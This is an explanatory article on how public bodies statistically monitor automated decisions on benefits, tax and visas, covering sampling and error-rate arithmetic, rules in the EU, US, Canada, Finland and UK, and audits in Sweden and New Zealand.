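# Statistical monitoring of automated public decisions, and whether its findings change later decisions

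## What is statistical monitoring of automated decisions, and what does it stand in for?

Statistical monitoring of automated public decisions means using samples, rates and trends to judge a large number of decisions together, instead of reviewing each one. The decisions concern matters such as benefits, tax, visas and licences. A decision is automated if software makes it alone, or largely shapes it by scoring, sorting or calculating. Public bodies make millions of these decisions, and most are never challenged or reviewed.

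In Brazil, software at the social security institute, the INSS, analysed 2.2 million benefit claims in 2023, 70% more than the year before, according to the news site Anota Manaus. Suppose one claim came from a woman seeking a pension. The program found too few months of contributions on record and refused her, and no official read the file. She did not appeal in time, because she assumed the computer was right or did not know how to object. Unless she applies again, any mistake in her case will come to light only if an auditor draws her file in a random sample.

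Brazil's federal audit court, the TCU, checked automatic refusals like hers from January to May 2024 and found fault with 10.94% of them. It found fault with 13.20% of the refusals that officials issued by hand in 2023 (Correio da Manhã, 2025). Each percentage is an error rate, the share of decisions (or, in other programmes, of money paid) that a check finds wrong. For the woman with the pension claim, the rate for automatic refusals means there is about a one in nine chance that her refusal was faulty. She cannot learn from it whether hers was, and if the auditors never opened her file, the refusal stands. The two percentages don't prove that the software is more careful than the officials. They cover different years and probably different kinds of claims, since agencies tend to leave difficult files to people.

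### Three kinds of automation

The pension refusal came from fixed rules in code, which required a minimum number of months of contributions. A program like this treats identical files identically. If the programmers misread the statute, everyone in the same position, perhaps thousands of people, gets the same wrong answer, and checking one file carefully may be enough to expose the fault.

Risk scoring is less clear-cut. A model, usually fitted to past cases, gives each claim a score, and claims above some threshold go to an official as referrals. The TCU itself uses a similar method in its continuous audit of Brazilian benefits. Its data analysis identifies payments with a high probability of error, which the court sends to the INSS to examine. An official still decides each referral, but the score determines which claims are examined closely, and claims below the threshold may never reach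 a person.

Other systems draft or recommend a decision for an official to sign. *Improving the Quality of Mass Justice* (Daniel Ho, David Marcus and Gerald Ray, The Regulatory Review, 2022) describes a tool of this kind at the US Social Security Administration, which checks draft decisions for more than 30 types of possible error before the adjudicator issues them. It is hard to know how much of the final decision is the official's own when a computer drafts or recommends it, because an official who agrees with the computer in 98 cases out of 100 may have checked all of them or none.

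Some official definitions cover all three. The definition in the New Zealand Law Commission's *Law Commission to review automated decision-making by government* (2026) includes any digital technology that assists a decision-making process. Britain has no complete official count, but the charity Public Law Project keeps its own register, which by 2025 had recorded 55 algorithmic tools in administrative decision-making (*Public law litigation in the automated state*).

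### What individual review gives the person

Individual review is a new examination of a decision about one person, by the body that made it, a tribunal, an ombudsman or a court. What the person gains from the review depends a good deal on who conducts it.

The cheapest form is administrative review, in which a different official of the same body reconsiders the case. Tomlinson and Thomas (2019), in *A Different Tale of Judicial Power*, traced its rapid growth in the United Kingdom. Benefit claimants must now go through a "mandatory reconsideration" before they can appeal to a tribunal, and administrative review has replaced long-established appeal rights in immigration cases. Departments defend it as a quick way to correct casework errors, but Tomlinson and Thomas conclude that, in practice, it has weakened people's ability to get redress.

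A tribunal's judges are independent of the department. They can meet the claimant, draw out evidence that the file lacks, and replace the department's decision with their own. A court hearing a judicial review decides only whether the decision was lawful, and if it was not, the public body must usually decide again. An ombudsman investigates complaints of bad administration and can recommend an apology, a payment or a change of practice, but generally cannot overturn the decision. In the United States, the classic example is the welfare hearing at issue in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, a 1970 Supreme Court case. Under the New York rules described in Open Casebook's text of the judgment, a recipient who won got back all the money wrongly withheld, and one who lost could then go to court.

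All of these remedies attach to a named person, and their weakness is that nearly all of them require that person to act first. *The New Due Process* (Marcus, Engstrom and Setzer, 2026) cites a 1965 study of several hundred American welfare claimants, in which only two of those refused aid knew enough about the hearing process to use it. *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (Ho, Marcus and Ray, 2021) points out that detention also affects how likely an immigrant is to appeal, however flawed the judge's order. An agency that judged its work by its appeals would therefore be looking at cases that *Managing Street-Level Arbitrariness* (Ho and Sherman, 2017) calls "neither random nor representative".

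Those American findings concern decisions by officials. Automation adds another difficulty, because a flaw in code or in a model may not be visible in a single case file. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, made public sector automated decision-making a project in its *14th programme of Law Reform* (2025). It considers judicial review "not well-suited" to scrutinising automated decisions, according to Legal Futures' *Automated decision-making among new Law Commission projects*.

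### What a sample gives the agency

Suppose an agency's software refuses 100,000 claims in a year. The agency picks 400 of these refusals at random, so every refusal has the same chance of selection, whether or not the claimant complained. A trained reviewer decides each of the 400 claims afresh. The agency treats the reviewer's answer, called the reference decision, as correct and counts an error wherever the software's answer differs. It finds 40 errors, a rate of 10%.

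A different 400 files would have given a slightly different count. The margin of error expresses how far luck in the draw could have moved the result, and for a simple random sample it is roughly

2 × √( p × (1 − p) / n )

where p is the error rate in the sample and n the number of files. With p at 0.10 and n at 400 this comes to 0.03, or three percentage points, so the agency can put the true rate between about 7% and 13%. (If it repeated the exercise many times, some 95 in 100 of such ranges would contain the true rate.) Halving the margin takes four times as many files, 1,600 in place of 400. A real example comes from a TCU audit of a Brazilian benefit for poor people who are old or disabled: from household visits its auditors estimated that 6.3% of recipients showed signs of an income above the legal limit, give or take one point. That audit dealt with who was on the payroll, whatever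 had put them there.

The margin of error covers only the chance involved in which cases are sampled. A larger sample will not help if the reviewers misread the rules or apply a looser standard than a tribunal would. In the audit of the INSS, 10.94% of automatic refusals had an outright error, and Anota Manaus reports that 28.64% had inconsistencies that could lead to a wrong refusal. The software's measured error rate depends heavily on whether reviewers count those inconsistencies as errors.

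The agency can also use its 400 files to follow trends and compare groups. If next year's sample contains 34 errors, the sample's error rate will have fallen from 10% to 8.5%, but chance could easily produce a fall of that size, so it would be rash to announce an improvement. To compare groups, suppose 40 of the 400 claimants needed an interpreter and the software got eight of their claims wrong, a rate of 20% against 9% for everybody else. With only 40 files, the margin of error is nearly 13 points, so the agency would have to draw more claims from that group to find out whether the gap is real.

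An error rate of 10% implies about 10,000 wrong refusals in the year, but the reviewers have found only 40 of them. The other 9,960 or so are among the unopened files, so there is no list of everyone who was wrongly refused.

Risk scoring needs a different count, because the software can make two kinds of error. For example, a model might score 1,000 claims, 50 of which contain a real problem, and refer 100 to officials, who find a problem in 30. The other 70 are wrongly flagged cases, whose claimants were investigated, and perhaps paid late, although their claims were in order. The 900 claims that the model passed include the remaining 20 with a problem, which are missed cases. The agency knows about the 70 because its officials opened the files, but to learn about the missed cases it must also check a control sample of cases picked at random, including ones the model would have passed,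 which officials examine in the same way as referrals. If the sample included 90 of the passed claims, officials would find two missed cases on average, from which the agency could roughly estimate the total.

### Mashaw's proposal and the recommendations of 1973 and 2021

The argument for monitoring decisions in bulk is older than the software that automates them. Jerry Mashaw, an American law professor, made it in a 1973 report for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, and in a 1974 article. Both dealt with officials' decisions on welfare and disability claims. Mashaw thought that the right to a hearing presupposed a claimant who was aggressive, well informed and good at presenting facts, or who had help from someone who was. Few actual claimants were like that. As Marcus and colleagues recount it, he wanted the agency,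 rather than the claimant, to be responsible for finding errors. The agency would set concrete standards for accuracy, timeliness and fairness, continually audit its decisions against them, and respond to recurring failures with training, money or staff.

ACUS's *Quality Assurance Systems in the Adjudication of Claims of Entitlement to Benefits*, adopted on 8 June 1973, urged agencies to begin at once on "statistical quality assurance reporting systems". These were part of a programme with "three connected operations": developing ways to measure decisions, applying them continuously, and using the results to identify where the agency needed to improve. The figures should separate the outcome of a claim from the effort spent gathering evidence for it. They should also identify the office or, where appropriate, the individual adjudicator, so that someone could act on a bad result. ACUS also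 wanted agencies to find out how far a claimant's money, social status or access to a representative affected the decision.

Mashaw (1980) later observed, in *How Much of What Quality?*, that an average disability claim was worth about $30,000 and cost less than $500 to decide. On a naive calculation, a gain of one percentage point in accuracy would justify spending 60% more on administration. He distrusted this calculation because a wrongful grant costs the taxpayer $30,000, whereas a wrongful refusal saves the taxpayer that amount and harms the claimant who goes without it. Refusing somebody who plainly cannot work also does far more harm than misjudging a borderline case that sensible adjudicators might decide differently. An error rate counts both errors equally, so two agencies with the same 10% error rate may be doing very different amounts of harm.

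Many agencies had tried some version of the 1973 scheme by December 2021, when ACUS returned to the subject based on the report by Ho, Marcus and Ray. ACUS's *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (2021) is mostly advice on design, including the drawbacks of each method of choosing cases. Reviewing every case is impractical at high volume. With a purely random sample, reviewers may spend much of their time on cases without errors. Oversampling the types of case with known problems, or selecting them directly, finds more of those problems but can miss unexpected ones. The 2021 text also allows for data analysis and artificial intelligence to help reviewers spot errors, provided that these tools do not replace the reviewers' own judgement.

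### Adding to review, or replacing it

In 2021, ACUS described quality assurance as a supplement to appeals, "not primarily concerned with error correction in individual cases". It advised agencies to tell their decision-makers and trainers about recurring problems, but only to consider whether to tell the officials who can remedy errors in decisions already issued. So even a claimant whose file is sampled, and whose refusal the reviewer finds wrong, cannot count on hearing about it.

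That may be tolerable where the sample supplements a working right of appeal. The claimant who objects gets a decision about her own case, and the agency learns something about the claimants who never object. It is harder to accept when the sample is the only check left. Some writers have openly proposed partial substitution. Citron (2008), for example, argued in *Technological Due Process* that automation had made parts of adversarial justice, in which each side contests the case before a neutral judge, ineffective, and that quality control could "partially replace" those parts. Whether this is fair to the individual is a question of due process. But replacement also happens without anyone arguing for it. The woman in Brazil still had a right of appeal on paper, but after the deadline passed, the only remaining check on the refusal of her claim was a sample that probably didn't include her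 file.

How well a sample serves in that role depends on whether the measurement is right and whether anyone acts on it. An agency can do well at one and fail at the other. In the 1980s the US Department of Veterans Affairs was paying about $14 billion a year in compensation and pensions, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress. The department relied on a system called Statistical Quality Control to learn how often it decided claims wrongly. GAO's *Veterans' Benefits* (1989) found that regional offices had not picked their samples at random, and that the same staff decided claims and checked them for errors. The error rates that reached headquarters were therefore close to worthless, however diligently officials there might have acted on them. In its *Veterans' Benefits* follow-up, GAO noted that the department had begun to require random selection.

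Choosing cases at random does not guarantee that reviewing them improves decisions. At the Board of Veterans' Appeals, which hears veterans' challenges to decisions by the Department of Veterans Affairs, a later programme chose draft decisions at random and gave them to an elite group of attorneys to correct. In *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 of the Board's cases, all decided by human judges, and found that reviewed decisions fared no better afterwards than unreviewed ones. They say the Board kept the programme largely to satisfy Congress.

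## What must public bodies monitor by law, and how much do they do?

Legal rules on AI, or on automation in general, now require agencies that automate decisions to monitor their systems. The rules differ in when they take effect, who can see the findings, and what must happen after a bad one. They generally let the agency choose how many cases to check and what error rate is too high.

### The EU AI Act

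The EU AI Act has been in force since August 2024, but most of its duties on public bodies have yet to begin. These duties concern "high-risk" systems, which for government are mainly those used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as deciding who qualifies for public benefits or examining visa and asylum applications. The Act divides responsibility between the deployer, which uses a system, and the provider, which develops it (or has it developed) and puts it into service under its own name. An agency that buys a model from a software firm is only a deployer, while one that builds its own is also the provider.

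According to the European Commission's online text of *Article 26*, a deployer must monitor the system's operation using the provider's instructions for use and pass relevant information back to the provider. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider and the national regulator without undue delay, and suspend use. It must report serious incidents immediately. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and at least six months. If an agency keeps them for only six months, an auditor who samples last year's refusals may find that the record of how the software reached them is gone.

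Article 26 sets no interval for monitoring, and because deployers must monitor on the basis of the provider's instructions, the provider has a good deal of influence over what they check. Article 72, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, requires providers to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's lifetime, so that they notice any need for corrective action. Some of those data will come from deployers, but Article 72 does not mention a control sample, so an agency that investigates only referrals will have no figures on missed cases to send.

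*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) delayed the duties for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national regulators were running late. A system already in use by then comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A benefits model that an agency launched in 2020 and never redesigned could therefore run until August 2030 before these duties applied. Its error rate may well change in the meantime as claimants' circumstances and the benefit rules change, which statisticians call drift. The Commission was also supposed to adopt a binding template for the provider's monitoring plan by February 2026, but it will instead issue guidance that includes a template, due by 2 September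 2027.

The same amendments removed an obstacle to comparing groups. An agency cannot tell whether a model treats an ethnic minority worse unless it knows who belongs to that minority, and data protection law restricts the use of ethnicity data. The Act originally let providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias, where strictly necessary and under safeguards. Deployers, including public agencies, now have the same permission but are not required to use it.

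Under Article 26, a claimant learns that a high-risk system is involved in her case, but the article gives her no right to see the monitoring figures. Public bodies that enforce fundamental rights, including equality bodies, can ask the national regulator for documents kept under the Act if they need them for their work, and the regulator can obtain them from the agency. Public authorities must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system, according to a commentary published with *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*. Because that assessment is a forecast, it can be tested only by later monitoring.

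All of this applies only to AI, which the Act defines as a system that "infers" from its input how to generate outputs. The Act's preamble excludes software that only executes rules written by people, so the program that refused the Brazilian woman's pension would probably be exempt. The boundary is unclear, though, because the 2026 amendments list expert systems and knowledge-based systems as types of AI.

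### The American memorandum

In the United States, the main instrument is memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025 by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies' spending and management. It covers "high-impact" AI, defined as AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. A system can be high-impact even if an official approves every decision.

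Agencies must test such a system before launch, complete an impact assessment, and update that assessment periodically. Mondaq's *Watch what the federal government does not what it says* lists seven minimum practices, including ongoing monitoring with periodic human review. Each agency's chief AI officer must set up the process for measuring performance.

OMB's memorandum *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* is stricter than most rules of its kind about what must follow a bad result. If a high-impact AI system is not performing "at an appropriate level", the agency must have a plan to discontinue it until the problem is fixed. An agency that could not show within 365 days that it followed the minimum practices had to safely stop using the system. But OMB does not put a number on the appropriate level, so an agency that tolerated 10% wrong refusals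 and one that tolerated 2% could both say that their systems pass.

A chief AI officer can waive a requirement by finding in writing that compliance would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. OMB requires the officer to renew each waiver every year, report it within 30 days and publish a summary with the reasons. Small, short pilots that meet certain conditions are exempt, and so are the intelligence agencies. Most other agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses at least once a year. Outsiders can therefore learn that a system exists and that its agency has waived a safeguard, but the memorandum does not require agencies to publish the system's error rate.

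### Canada, Finland and the United Kingdom

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making ties the amount of monitoring to a score. A department fills in a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and the weighted answers place its system on one of four impact levels. According to *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), departments with level 2 systems, whose effects are moderate and reversible, must obtain a peer review, keep records of consultation, review the system every quarter and carry out basic bias testing. They must also ensure that officials can override the system and that the people affected have some means of recourse.

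Finland's 2023 rules apply at an earlier stage. According to a City of Helsinki document, an authority may let software close a case without an official's approval only if nothing in the case needs individual judgement, or if an official has already judged the part that does. The authority uses a preliminary examination to identify which cases qualify, and writes processing rules based on the relevant law. Chapter 6a of Act 906/2019, on information management in public administration, governs how the authority introduces the system. Limiting software to clear-cut cases should make errors easier to recognise, because two trained reviewers will seldom disagree about the right answer. But the preliminary examination cannot produce an error rate, because it takes place before the software has decided any cases.

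The United Kingdom relies on more general law. The public sector equality duty, in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, requires public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity. It applies to both officials' decisions and software, and it continues for as long as the body uses a system. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that a police force had breached the duty because it never satisfied itself that its facial recognition software was free of unacceptable bias by race or sex. A body that buys a system therefore cannot rely on the supplier's word alone. The duty does not dictate an outcome, so a department that finds a disparity and considers it properly may keep using the system, unless the disparity is itself unlawful discrimination.

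The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the British rules on significant decisions made by software alone. An agency using software this way must tell the person about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Like most forms of individual review, these safeguards rely on the person to act. They do not require the agency to find out how often its software makes mistakes, and they do not apply if an official was meaningfully involved in the decision.

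Courts may end up asking for the figures anyway. In his lecture *AI and Public Law*, Sales (2025), a justice of the UK Supreme Court, noted that bias in an opaque system may be very hard to detect until the system has made enough decisions for patterns to appear. He suggested that a court reviewing such a decision should examine whether the official considered the system's performance and accuracy "in the live environment". A department that had never measured live accuracy would have little to show. But the lecture is not a ruling, and he left open whether a claimant would have to prove that the entire system was flawed, which would be a much harder case to bring.

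| Rules | Who monitors what | How often | Who sees the results | What a bad result requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Annex III uses | Deployer watches operation; provider analyses performance | No fixed interval | Provider; regulator if there is a risk or serious incident; rights bodies on request | Report the risk and suspend use |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Agency monitors high-impact AI | Ongoing | OMB; the public sees inventories and waivers | Discontinue until fixed |
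| Canada's Directive, level 2 | Department reviews the system and tests for bias | Quarterly reviews | The public sees the assessment and peer review | Override and recourse must be available |
| UK equality duty | Public body considers effects on protected groups | Continuing, no fixed interval | No general duty to publish a system's results | Due regard, and change if the disparity is unlawful |
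| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | No duty to measure decisions in bulk | None | The person learns about her own decision | Human intervention if she asks |

### Agencies that classify their own systems

How much an agency has to do often depends on how it describes its own system. In Canada, the department's answers to the questionnaire determine its system's impact level. In the United States, certain uses count as high-impact by default, but an official can record in writing that a particular system does not meet the definition. The EU Act lets the provider of an Annex III system conclude that the system poses no significant risk, if the provider documents the assessment and registers the system. Providers cannot do this for systems that profile individuals, so most benefit fraud models should still be covered by the Act.

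The American deadline of 3 April 2026 gave an early indication of how such discretion works. The news site FedScoop asked 28 federal agencies what they had done to meet it. Several, including the departments of Labor, State and Veterans Affairs, had met the requirements. Others had reclassified some of their systems or still had work to finish, and a few seemed to have missed the deadline. According to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, the departments of Homeland Security and Justice were among those lagging. Homeland Security handles much of the immigration system, where a wrong decision can be very hard to undo. The reclassifications are harder to interpret, because some of those systems may never have belonged in the high-impact category, and FedScoop had found earlier that some agencies used more elaborate processes than others to decide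 which systems did.

### What Swedish agencies checked

Sweden offers better evidence on practice, because its auditors examined the same agencies twice. The Swedish National Audit Office's *Automated decision-making in public administration* (2020) began by surveying agencies. The 13 that replied had made 148 million decisions about individuals and companies in 2019, and software made 121 million of these (82%) with no official involved. Swedish agencies had been automating decisions since the 1970s, and the survey found none made with AI. The software applied fixed rules, so most of these decisions would fall outside the EU Act.

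The auditors then examined three agencies that accounted for 80% of the automated decisions. They looked at parental benefit at the Social Insurance Agency, individuals' annual income tax at the Tax Agency and learner's permits at the Transport Agency. Automation had sped up decisions without raising administrative costs, and it had made treatment somewhat more equal because every case passed through the same automatic controls. All three agencies worked systematically to make sure their IT systems worked correctly.

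The agencies did much less to check whether the decisions were right. The auditors reported that the agencies monitored fully automated decisions only to a limited extent and did too few manual checks on cases with a high risk of fraud or error. As a result, they lacked a good enough basis for detecting and correcting wrong decisions. Software can pass every technical test and still apply a misread statute, and the agencies said that translating legislation into code was critical to getting decisions right.

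The three agencies could have checked a useful sample of decisions without a huge amount of work. They ran 46 automated processes between them. Sampling 400 decisions a year from each would have given reviewers 18,400 files to check, roughly one in every 5,000 automated decisions. By the formula in the previous section, that would have measured each process's error rate to within three percentage points, or better where errors were rarer than one in ten. The auditors saw a risk that agencies had too often given manual control and follow-up a low priority.

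The auditors recommended that all three agencies follow up their automated decisions to ensure that they were correct. They also wanted the government to commission guidance on automated decision-making from the Agency for Digital Government. The government replied to parliament in February 2021, according to a parliamentary committee report (Riksdagen 2021). The Swedish National Audit Office normally returns to an audit of this kind after four to five years, according to its *Follow-up of our audits*.

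When the audit office followed up, it found that the agencies had done little to act on its advice to check automated decisions (Riksrevisionen, the office's Swedish name, 2025). The Tax Agency and the Transport Agency had not increased their checks. The Social Insurance Agency said that development work was under way, but that it had begun before the audit finished and would probably have continued without it. The government never commissioned the guidance, although two public bodies published reports on the subject on their own initiative. The Transport Agency did act on another recommendation from the same audit, to consider automating more of its learner's permit decisions.

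Swedish agencies usually take some action on their auditors' recommendations. The 2025 report covered 27 audits from the same period, and the audited agencies had taken some action on 87% of the recommendations addressed to them. Their response to advice to check automated decisions was therefore unusually weak. The follow-up does not establish why. One possible reason is that an agency has to fund new checks straight away and may find errors it then has to explain, while most of the claimants who would benefit do not know that anything is wrong.

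### The risk model that outsiders examined

From 2013 the Social Insurance Agency also used a machine learning model to score parents who claimed a benefit for time off work with a sick child. A high enough score automatically triggered an investigation. The agency's 2020 audit nevertheless recorded no decisions made with AI. That record could be accurate if the model only selected parents for investigation and someone else decided their claims. A count of automated decisions can easily omit a system like this, even though it determines who is investigated.

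Journalists exposed the disparity. Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model* recounts a joint investigation, published in November 2024, by the non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet. They found that the model disproportionately and wrongly flagged women, people with foreign backgrounds, people on low incomes and people without a degree. They also found that it was largely ineffective at identifying men and rich people who had committed fraud. This second finding concerns missed cases, which nobody can count from the flagged claims alone. Computer Weekly doesn't give the size of the gaps or explain how they were calculated, so its account is better evidence for the direction of the disparity than for its scale.

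The agency responded at the time that the system complied fully with Swedish law, and that applicants entitled to the benefit would receive it whether or not the model had flagged them. This defence does not account for the time and worry an investigation causes an honest parent. The agency also declined to explain how the model worked, saying that people could use the details to avoid detection.

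Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, opened an inspection in June 2025. During the inspection, the agency using the model took it out of use, and in November IMY closed the case because any risks had ceased. The agency said it had stopped using the model to assess whether it complied with the EU AI Act. It had no plans to bring the model back, since employers now supplied data on absences that it expected to be reasonably accurate. The Act therefore had an effect early, since its rules might not have applied to an unchanged model until August 2030. By then, however, the model had been used to select people for investigation for about twelve years, and reporters had been the ones to bring the disparity to public attention. In Britain, too, an outside group, the Public Law Project, had to use freedom of information law to obtain the Department for Work and Pensions' own fairness assessment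 of a benefits model.

### What Canada publishes about its visa triage

Canada's immigration department, IRCC, publishes the impact assessment for its visa system. The system sorts applications for temporary resident (visitor) visas by complexity and automatically approves the eligibility part of some of them. Das and colleagues compared this assessment, and the National Research Council's peer review of the model, with what applicants wrote on Reddit.

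According to the published documents, only officers refuse applications, and they screen even the automatically approved cases for other grounds of inadmissibility. They do not see the triage rules or the system's analysis, so that the model does not sway them. The model is a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions that a person can follow. The reviewers suggested trying more complex methods, but the department kept the tree because it was easier to explain. The reviewers also endorsed retraining it every three months.

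The documents say much less about results. Only nine of the assessment's 65 risk questions ask for a written explanation. Das and colleagues found little in it about which features of an application the model uses, how it defines its complexity tiers, or how the sorting affects an application's outcome. The department reports that it has processes for bias testing, data quality and logging overrides, but repeatedly notes that many of these materials are not public. A reader can confirm that the department has a procedure for bias testing but cannot learn whether the model is biased. The department could meet all the level 2 duties without giving outsiders an error rate to compare with next year's.

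The assessment also rates the system's effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", partly because it only sorts applications and automates only favourable findings. The Reddit posts suggest that this view is too narrow. Applicants exchanged waiting times to estimate when they might get an answer, and compared bank balances and family ties to guess what an officer would accept. One woman, who was expecting a baby in November, did not know whether to apply again for her parents to visit after an earlier refusal. Only about 5% of roughly 3,200 posts were specifically about these visas, and people who post on such forums are not a random sample of applicants. The posts also do not show that the model caused any particular delay or refusal. But if sorting leaves some applications waiting longer than others, it harms people in a way that a bias test confined to approvals and refusals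 would not detect.

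## How is the quality of automated decisions measured?

To measure its error rate, an agency has to define what counts as an error, draw a sample of cases, have reviewers decide those cases again, calculate the rate, and repeat the process often enough to notice a change. Canada's immigration department does not publish this kind of error rate. The calculation is fairly simple, but the choices that come before it are harder, and several of them can change the result by more than the margin of error.

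### What counts as an error

Agencies define a good decision differently. Ho, Marcus and Ray's report for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) quotes several American agencies' definitions, all written for decisions made by officials rather than automated systems. The Social Security Administration wants a decision to be factually accurate, procedurally adequate, supported by the record and in line with policy. The Board of Veterans' Appeals counts a decision as accurate if it is "deficiency free". The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees, also considers style and citation formatting, so a reviewer there could mark down a decision that gave the employee what the law required. Comparing error rates between these agencies is close to meaningless because they count different things as errors. An agency that wants to know how many people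 got the wrong answer has to count wrong outcomes separately from other faults.

For payments, an agency must also choose whether to count the wrong decisions or the money paid in error. Suppose it pays ten people $200 each, when one of them should have received $180 and another $220. Two of the ten decisions are wrong. The errors total $40, which is 2% of the $2,000 paid, but if the agency subtracts the underpayment from the overpayment, the net error is zero. In New Zealand, the Ministry of Social Development (MSD) published its first survey of whether people were getting their full and correct entitlements in December 2024. Four in ten were not getting the right amount, according to RNZ's *Fifth of beneficiaries paid too little, MSD survey shows* (2024). That figure covers payments in general, whether software or an official settled them, and does not measure the size of the typical mistake.

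Reviewers also need to know whether to apply the law as enacted or as the agency meant it to work. MSD faced this problem in 2026. That March, it began yearly checks that will cover about 330,000 people. MSD's *decisions for implementing the budget 2024 cost savings initiative* had proposed to Cabinet that mandatory reviews and automated decision-making be introduced together. Each person gets a form to confirm or correct. If they do not return it in time, payments "automatically stop on the due date", according to *Confirming your circumstances*, a page from Work and Income, the ministry's service arm.

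One of the payments that stopped was the Winter Energy Payment, a seasonal supplement for heating costs. The ministry had never intended pensioners to lose it over a late form, but the legislation lacked the clause that would have protected them. MSD's *Findings of review into suspension of some payments* (2026) put the number affected at 16,270. The ministry blames the gap in the law and does not mention a software fault, so by its account the suspensions followed the statute. A reviewer who decided those cases again would have found no errors under the statute, but would have found every suspension wrong under the policy.

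MSD's *Automated Decision Making Standard* (2022) requires regular checks that automated decisions continue "to produce expected results", but it does not specify whether the statute or the policy behind it determines what is expected. The payments began on 28 April, and on 30 April a member of staff asked why the new checks had suspended some of them. Staff, clients and MPs' offices asked more questions over the next three months, and each time they were told that the system was working as the legislation intended. The ministry did not classify the suspensions as errors during the 15 weeks between the first query and 13 August, when senior leaders learned of the full problem. Waatea News' *MSD KNEW WITHIN TWO DAYS* (2026), an indignant article, takes these dates from the ministry's review.

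### Drawing the sample

Once the agency has a definition, it needs a complete list of decisions to sample from. The list should include decisions that never led to a complaint or even a letter, such as payments that software renewed without a request.

Reviewing a random sample of decisions takes far less work than reviewing all of them. MSD estimated in its *Regulatory Impact Statement Automated decision making in the welfare system* that granting the Winter Energy Payment by hand would occupy about 600 full-time staff for eight weeks, since more than 900,000 people receive it. That is roughly 37 decisions per staff member per working day. At that pace, one reviewer could redo a random sample of 1,000 decisions in five to six weeks, though a careful review would probably take longer than a routine grant.

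Suppose software makes a million decisions in a year, and reviewers find 40 errors in a random sample of 1,000. The sample's error rate is 4%. By the formula given earlier, the margin of error is about 1.2 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 2.8% and 5.2%, or between 28,000 and 52,000 wrong decisions. The total number of decisions has almost no effect on the margin, so a sample of 1,000 from ten million decisions would give the same range of percentages.

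If a model had marked 10,000 of the million decisions as high-risk, a simple random sample of 1,000 would include only about ten of them. The agency can sample more of them by stratifying, which means dividing the decisions into groups and sampling each group separately. Suppose it checks 500 high-risk decisions and 500 of the other 990,000, and reviewers find 100 errors in the first group and five in the second.

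Adding these up gives 105 errors in 1,000 files, or 10.5%. As an estimate of the overall error rate that is far too high, because high-risk decisions make up half of the sample and only 1% of all decisions. The agency has to weight each file by the number of decisions it represents:

- each high-risk file represents 10,000 / 500 = 20 decisions, so 100 errors imply 2,000
- each other file represents 990,000 / 500 = 1,980 decisions, so five errors imply 9,900

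The total is 11,900 wrong decisions in a million, a rate of 1.19%. More than four fifths of them, 9,900, come from the group where reviewers found only five errors. An agency that checked only the high-risk cases, with no control sample, would not have known about these 9,900 errors.

The weighted figure depends heavily on those five files. If the reviewers had found eight errors in that group instead of five, the overall rate would have been 1.78%. The margin of error on the 1.19% is about 0.9 points, compared with 0.7 points for a simple random sample of the same size. The equal split does give a good estimate for the high-risk group, 20% plus or minus 3.6 points. An agency that mainly wanted the overall rate would do best to take only about 40 of its 1,000 files from the high-risk group. Agencies usually want both figures, so they have to compromise. Readers of the published rate need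 to know whether it is the weighted one.

### Deciding the cases again

Reviewers should decide each file without seeing the software's answer. A reviewer who sees the answer first is likely to look for reasons to agree with it, especially in a close case, so the measured error rate will be too low. Hiding the answer takes some preparation, because the file may contain a risk score, a copy of the decision letter or a record of later payments, any of which reveals the result. Reviewers should also see only the information the agency had on the day of the decision, because later events, such as an illness that began in June, do not make a refusal in March wrong.

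The agency also has to decide whether reviewers may collect new evidence. Reviewers who work only from the stored data will repeat any mistake in it. A reviewer who relied on an incomplete contribution record would refuse the Brazilian woman's pension, just as the program did.

Even careful reviewers miss errors and sometimes fault sound decisions. Suppose that they catch 60% of the real errors and wrongly fault 1% of the sound decisions. The agency can then correct its observed rate:

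true rate = (observed rate − share of sound decisions wrongly faulted) / (share of errors caught − share of sound decisions wrongly faulted)

If reviewers catch 60% of real errors and wrongly fault 1% of sound decisions, an observed error rate of 4% implies a true rate of (0.04 − 0.01) / (0.60 − 0.01), or about 5.1%. Among 1,000 files, about 51 would contain a real error. Reviewers would catch about 30 of these and miss about 20. They would also fault about ten of the 949 sound decisions, for a total of 40 faulted files. The reported rate is therefore too low, even though about a quarter of the faulted decisions were sound. If the agency reopened every faulted case, it would still not identify the people affected by the 20 or so missed errors.

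Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to reviews by language models and adds a confidence interval, and the same algebra works for human reviewers. The result depends on the accuracy of the two percentages used in the correction. If reviewers wrongly faulted 2% of sound decisions, the corrected rate in the example would fall from 5.1% to 3.4%. At 4%, it would be zero, because false alarms alone would account for all the faults they reported. The correction also magnifies the effect of chance, widening the original range of 2.8% to 5.2% to roughly 3.0% to 7.1%, without accounting for uncertainty in the two percentages.

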